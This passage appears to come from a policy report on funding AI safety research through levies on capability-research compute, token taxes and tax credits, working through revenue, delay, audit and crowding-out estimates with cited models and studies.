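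Requiring publication is the simplest safeguard against false claims. A company that has to publish all the research it claims credits for would hesitate to include its best methods for building stronger models. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel also propose taking back past credits from companies whose systems later fail badly. That might deter false claims, but the penalty would come only after the damage.

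### Safety research that makes models more capable

Some research improves both safety and capability. Researchers working to align AI with human wishes did much of the early work on training models with human feedback, which later helped turn raw language models into popular chatbots. Arbel notes that scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable, so a developer can show progress on safety without doing any safety research.

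The AI Futures Project assumes that published safety research helps capabilities a fifth as much as capability research does. If so, the extra $4 billion of safety compute in the running example would help capabilities as much as another $800 million of capability compute. If the chips came from customers or new purchases, the endpoint would arrive about six days sooner by Gan's formula. That would more than cancel the four-day delay from a 10 percent levy at the middle elasticity.

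If the $4 billion came out of capability research instead, the endpoint would arrive about a month late, even allowing for the help from safety work. A tax credit lets the developer decide whether the money comes out of capability research.

Gan compares whether a regulator should take compute from customers or from capability research, based on how much service customers lose. With the split used in the running example, customers lose less service if the compute is taken from them, provided that they can use the chips that capability research frees when it ends. If research takes more than about 64 percent of compute, they lose less if it is taken from capability research. Gan thinks Anthropic is past that point, though that holds only if free users take little of its compute.

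Gan also finds that safety compute does more good early, because what researchers learn makes every later model less dangerous. In a scenario with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, moving compute from customers to safety research, most heavily at the start, cuts the chance to 51 percent. In a scenario with a 25 percent chance, it falls to 14 percent. A credit could follow this pattern by starting at a high rate and declining on a published schedule. Developers would then do safety research sooner, just as a rising levy on capability research leads them to do that research sooner, which weakens the levy.

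### Definitions and audits

Larsen and Dean would count any work that helps capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would likewise rather misclassify harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research. They want a definition that still works when companies reframe what they do, and that reasonable experts would apply the same way.

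Both proposals are for limits on capability research, but a strict definition of safety research suits a credit too, because it keeps public money away from work that companies would do for profit. However, it also excludes some of the most useful safety research. For example, work on making a model's reasoning easier to check might also make the reasoning better. A government could pay a lower rate for mixed work, but companies would then argue over which rate applies as well as over what qualifies at all.

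To allow audits, Larsen and Dean propose that companies log every job on their chips, with its owner, code and data. AI classifiers and people would sort the jobs into categories, and the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 projects from outside capability research. These projects would be chosen at random, with more weight given to those that used more compute. If a quarter of the compute outside capability research were actually relabelled capability research, a sample of 30 would almost certainly include some of it. If only 5 percent were, there would be a one in five chance of missing it entirely. Even if the sample included a relabelled project, an auditor would still have to recognise it from the description.

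Larsen and Dean think basic checks would fail against a company determined to cheat, but stronger ones could limit the error to about 6 percent. That is accurate enough to enforce a deep cut in capability research. If it means 6 percent of all compute, however, it is too imprecise for a safety credit, because the error in the running example would be $2.4 billion, more than the developer's entire spending on safety compute. Auditors would have to examine the claimed projects one by one.

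They would also need more freedom to publish than outside evaluators have now. Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence in METR's assessment, saying the material could speed up other developers. A tax authority could see such material in confidence, as it already does with company accounts. But the more often developers give that reason for withholding research they have claimed as safety work, the weaker publication becomes as a test of whether it was.

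## Using levy revenue to pay for safety work

If the elasticity were 1, using a tax credit to triple safety research at the developer in the running example would cost the government about $4 billion a year. A levy on capability research could raise that money. Even a 10 percent levy, which would barely slow development, would bring in almost as much as the developer now spends on safety compute. Safety research would gain the full amount only if Congress reserved the money for it and developers kept up their own spending.

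### What a small levy raises

Suppose a developer divides 100 units of compute as Gan assumes, with 50 for capability research, 5 for safety and 45 for customers, and the government charges a 10 percent levy on the compute used for capability research. With an elasticity of 1, the developer cuts capability research to 45.5 units, so the levy raises about 4.5. Spending all of that on safety would increase safety spending from 5 units to 9.5. In the running example, that adds $1.8 billion a year to the existing $2 billion. Under Gan's delay formula, the developer would reach the endpoint about half a month later than the 18 months it would take at full speed.

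The table repeats this calculation for other rates. It treats compute as the whole cost of research.

| Levy on capability research | Revenue if *e* = 0.3 | Delay if *e* = 0.3 | Revenue if *e* = 1 | Delay if *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.9bn | 5 days | $1.8bn | 16 days |
| 25% | $4.7bn | 11 days | $4.0bn | 1.3 months |
| 100% | $16.2bn | 1.2 months | $10.0bn | 4.1 months |

At low rates, officials can predict a levy's revenue much better than the delay it causes. If the elasticity is 1 rather than 0.1, the delay from a 10 percent levy increases tenfold, but the revenue falls by less than a tenth. At higher rates, the developer's response reduces the revenue more. With an elasticity of 1, a 100 percent levy raises only 5.5 times as much money as a 10 percent levy.

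Nearly doubling the money for safety compute, from 5 units to 9.5, would speed up safety learning by only about 19 percent under Gan's assumptions. Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because developers also learn by studying the models they already run, and that the other half grows with the square root of safety compute.

Safety researchers would also need to find chips to rent with the levy revenue. If the elasticity is 1, the developer gives up $1.8 billion of compute and pays $1.8 billion in levy, so the researchers could rent exactly the chips it stops using. If the elasticity is 0.3, the developer gives up less than $0.6 billion of compute and pays $1.9 billion. The other $1.4 billion of chips would have to come from new supply or other buyers, and while chips are scarce, some of the money would only push up prices.

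Safety research that also helps capabilities would cancel part of the delay. The AI Futures Project assumes that it helps a fifth as much as capability research does. Under that assumption, the delay at an elasticity of 0.3 shrinks from five days to about a day and a half.

Levy revenue would also arrive later than Gan's best plan needs it. Because compute doubles every six months, a levy at a constant rate would raise only a seventh of its revenue in the first six months of Gan's period and four sevenths in the last six. Gan's best plan starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and falls back to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability. A government could borrow against later revenue, or start with a high rate and lower it on a published schedule. A falling rate would also give developers a reason to postpone capability research.

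### Customers or capability research

Extra safety compute has to come from customers or from capability research, and Gan asks which option hurts customers less. If it comes from customers, new models still arrive on time, but customers get less service until the endpoint. If it comes from capability research, customers keep their current service, but better models arrive later, and so do the chips freed when that research ends. Slower research improves safety in one way, because researchers learn more before each new level of capability, but worsens it in another, because the developer spends longer running dangerous models.

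The benefit is larger in Gan's baseline, where moving a percentage point of compute to safety from capability research reduces danger 25 percent more than moving it from customers, but delays the endpoint by about three days. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much compute customers would get once the frontier is finished. If they could use all the chips that research released, their share would rise to 95 percent, so delay would hurt them a lot and the compute for safety should come from their share. If they could use none of those chips, their share would stay at 45 percent and capability research should contribute. The two sources are equally good when customers' later share is 63.5 percent.

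This threshold is sensitive to the assumptions. If the regulator asks customers to give up about a third of their service during the period instead of about a ninth, the threshold rises above 100 percent, so capability research is always the cheaper source. If safety research is a tenth as productive as Gan assumes, the threshold falls to 38 percent, and customers should pay even if they could never use the released chips. For Anthropic, Gan finds that capability research is the cheaper source.

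The modelled benefits are large. Gan's starting scenario has a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Moving 9.8 percentage points of compute from customers to safety, and keeping it there, lowers the chance to 58 percent. If customers make the same total sacrifice early, the chance falls to 51 percent. These figures follow from the assumed risk and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75 percent from the AI Futures Project and set the productivity of safety research to match that group's guess that a careful slowdown would cut the risk to 40 percent, so the model assumes that safety research works well. It also assumes that the danger ends at the model's endpoint. In one test where the danger continues afterwards, a similar plan leaves the chance of catastrophe at 99 percent.

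A token tax takes money from customers, and a levy on research compute takes it from capability research. Neither matches Gan's comparison exactly, because Gan's model has no prices. In the running example, moving 9.8 points of compute would cost $3.9 billion a year. A token tax of about 5.5 percent on $73 billion of revenue would raise that much. But if customers' demand had an elasticity of 0.5, they would buy only 2.6 percent fewer tokens, which would free about $0.5 billion of compute. Freeing the whole $3.9 billion through lower demand would take a token tax of about 63 percent. At modest rates, then, customers would pay for the safety work, but the tax would free little compute for it.

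The revenue from a token tax also depends on who is exempt. *Position* proposes taxing only final consumers and exempting businesses that use AI to make other products, to avoid distorting AI development. Businesses provide roughly four fifths of Anthropic's revenue. If the same share were exempt for the developer in the running example, a 3 percent token tax would raise about $0.4 billion instead of $2.2 billion.

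A levy on research compute comes closer to Gan's comparison when developers respond strongly to it. With an elasticity of 1, a 23 percent levy would reproduce Gan's best constant plan for a developer that can't use the chips freed from research to serve customers. Capability research would fall to 40.7 percent of compute, safety would rise to 14.3 percent, and the endpoint would arrive 1.2 months late. With an elasticity of 0.3, the same cut in research would need a levy of about 99 percent. That levy would raise $16 billion, eight times what the developer now spends on safety compute.

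Nobody has yet decided who should pay for safety work. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to monitor their models and have independent auditors check the results. Gan points out that the accord sets aside no compute for safety research.

### How much safety work is worth paying for

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the roughly $10 million at which American agencies value a life when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's output per person. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to limit a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of those at risk.

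Whether any spending is worthwhile depends on a simple test. In Jones's main case, the chance that AI kills everyone is 1 percent, and spending can remove at most half of that. Removing that half would be worth about 0.6 of a year's GDP. A whole year's GDP, if the country spent it all on the problem, would remove half of the removable risk, and the country has ten years to act. Spending is worthwhile if the product of the last three numbers is more than 1:

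$$0.5 \times 10 \times 0.6 = 3$$

The best level of spending in this case is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. If spending were a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best level would be zero.

Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for these numbers. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of simulations and zero in 33 percent. These shares count combinations of assumptions that Jones chose, so they don't mean there is a 65 percent chance that heavy spending is right. The weakest input is the effectiveness of spending, which nobody has measured.

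Jones's main results support spending more even though they count only people alive now. Shulman and Thornley, in a chapter for *Essays on Longtermism*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on catastrophic risks.

One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. A 10 percent levy on five developers like the one in the running example would raise about $9 billion, or 3 percent of that amount. A 10 percent tax on chips and servers would raise about $35 billion if they account for half of the hyperscalers' $700 billion of capital spending. Reaching $310 billion would take a rate of almost 90 percent, even if the companies bought as many chips as before.

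Jones ends the paper by asking whether governments should tax GPUs to fund safety research, and suggested this again in the interview, but has not modelled it. A chip tax could fund far more safety research than developers do now. The revenue could not plausibly reach Jones's spending totals, but it may not have to, because "spending" in the model covers anything that lowers the risk. The Covid-19 comparison includes lost output as spending, so the services customers lose when a levy delays better models would also count.

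### Whether developers would cut their own budgets

If the government pays for safety research, developers could spend less on it themselves, which economists call crowding out. If the developer in the running example cut its own safety budget by 50 cents for every dollar of public money, the $1.8 billion from a 10 percent levy would add only $0.9 billion of safety research. If it cut a full dollar for every public dollar, safety research would not grow.

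Most studies of public research grants do not find that companies cut their own research spending much in response. Fornaro describes a 2014 survey by Zúñiga-Vicente and co-authors in which about 60 percent of studies found that public support led companies to spend more of their own money. The rest found that companies spent less or that the effect was unclear. A 2015 review by Becker found that older studies tended to report that public support reduced company spending, while newer ones tended to report an increase. After correcting for publication bias, though, Dimos and co-authors found only a slight increase.

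These studies mostly cover research that companies expected to sell, and many of the companies were short of cash. Frontier developers are not, and they pay for some safety research because they think they should, or to protect their reputations. A developer with those motives might gladly leave the work to the government.

Levy revenue is probably least likely to replace a developer's own safety spending when it funds research that no customer will pay for. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that build products on a developer's AI and bear the cost when it misbehaves. These companies will pay more for a safer model, so the developer invests in safety, and competition among them generally leads it to invest more. Public money for that kind of work would mostly replace the developer's own. The legal study *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues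 that companies probably do too little exploratory safety research, because it has high upfront costs and rivals can use the results, so public grants remain essential. The study also suggests that if AI companies had to join a mutual insurer, which its members own, the insurer could fund shared safety research out of their premiums.

A government could also make grants conditional on developers keeping up their own safety research. The condition should set a fixed share of a developer's compute as it grows, such as today's 9 percent of research compute, so that the commitment does not shrink in relative terms as OpenAI's pledge did.

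A 10 percent levy on all compute would also add $0.2 billion a year to the safety bill of the developer in the running example. Jensen finds that when evenly matched developers compete, more expensive compute makes the outcome safer only if performance scales faster with spending than safety does. Exempting safety research from the levy would avoid the extra cost but bring back the problem of defining safety research.

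### People, models and time

Safety researchers could rent chips quickly, but hiring more people would take longer. If they spent the $1.8 billion in the proportions used for research in general, about $540 million would go to staff. At an assumed $500,000 each, that would pay for roughly 1,100 researchers, but many people with the right experience already work for the developers. Government agencies would find it hard to hire them because, as Faivre and Cen note, governments struggle to compete with private companies for AI talent.

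Some of the money would therefore go into higher pay. Fornaro reports that when the US Department of Energy gave research grants to small companies, the companies grew, but earnings rose mainly for people who already worked there. Paying existing safety teams more might still help if it kept them from moving to capability research.

Public research can also take a long time to produce benefits. Fieldhouse and Mertens, in another study that Fornaro reviews, found that American public research outside defence took more than eight years to raise productivity. Useful safety findings could come sooner, but Gan's whole period lasts 18 months. That is a reason to start collecting the levy well before the period begins, and to give the first money to existing teams.

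Outside researchers also need access to the most capable models, which developers often keep to themselves for months, and renting chips doesn't provide it. A government could let developers pay part of the levy with computing time and supervised access to unreleased models. It would then have computing time even when chips were scarce. Developers would probably offer their least useful machines, so the rules would have to specify which chips and models count.

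### Keeping the money for safety research

Safety research would compete with many other uses for the revenue. Osmonbekov reports that Casar's token tax would pay for jobs. Hogg (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested taxing AI companies to fund a universal basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. Ramzanali's summary of what AI taxes could achieve mentions public revenue, the costs that data centres impose on their neighbours, layoffs and the power of large companies, but not safety research.

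Voters seem to want the revenue spent on workers. Ramzanali cites a poll in which 69 percent of working-class voters supported taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI and using the revenue to support those workers. Safety research might be easier to fund with a small, fixed share of a popular tax like this than with an unpopular tax spent only on safety.

A fee that never enters the general budget is harder to divert, and New York already charges one to AI developers. The state's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* requires large frontier developers to pay assessments that fund a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. That department, which regulates more than 3,000 banks, insurers and other financial institutions, already runs entirely on such fees, according to a document published by the New York State Assembly. But the AI fee funds oversight,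 and running a regulator costs little compared with a research programme. Britain's gambling levy, which began in 2025, reserves a fifth of its revenue for research on gambling and its harms.

Reserving money for a purpose does not guarantee results. From 1983, American utilities paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity into a federal fund for a permanent waste repository. The government collected tens of billions of dollars but never opened the repository, and it stopped charging the fee in 2014 after a court ruling.

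Revenue could also fall suddenly. If a government paused capability research, a levy on that research would raise no money just when safety researchers had the most time to use it. Babina and co-authors found that American university researchers published less and started fewer high-technology companies after large cuts in federal funding. A reserve fund, filled while revenue was high, would protect safety researchers from sudden cuts.

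A token tax would be a more reliable source of revenue than a levy on capability research if that research were paused. In the AI Futures Project's version of a pause, all of the companies' compute serves customers, so they would probably sell more tokens than before. A government that planned to limit capability research could therefore fund safety research with a token tax, and could use the levy if it planned to let capability research continue. The levy has a political drawback, because an agency that used it to pay for safety work would lose its budget if it ever stopped capability research.
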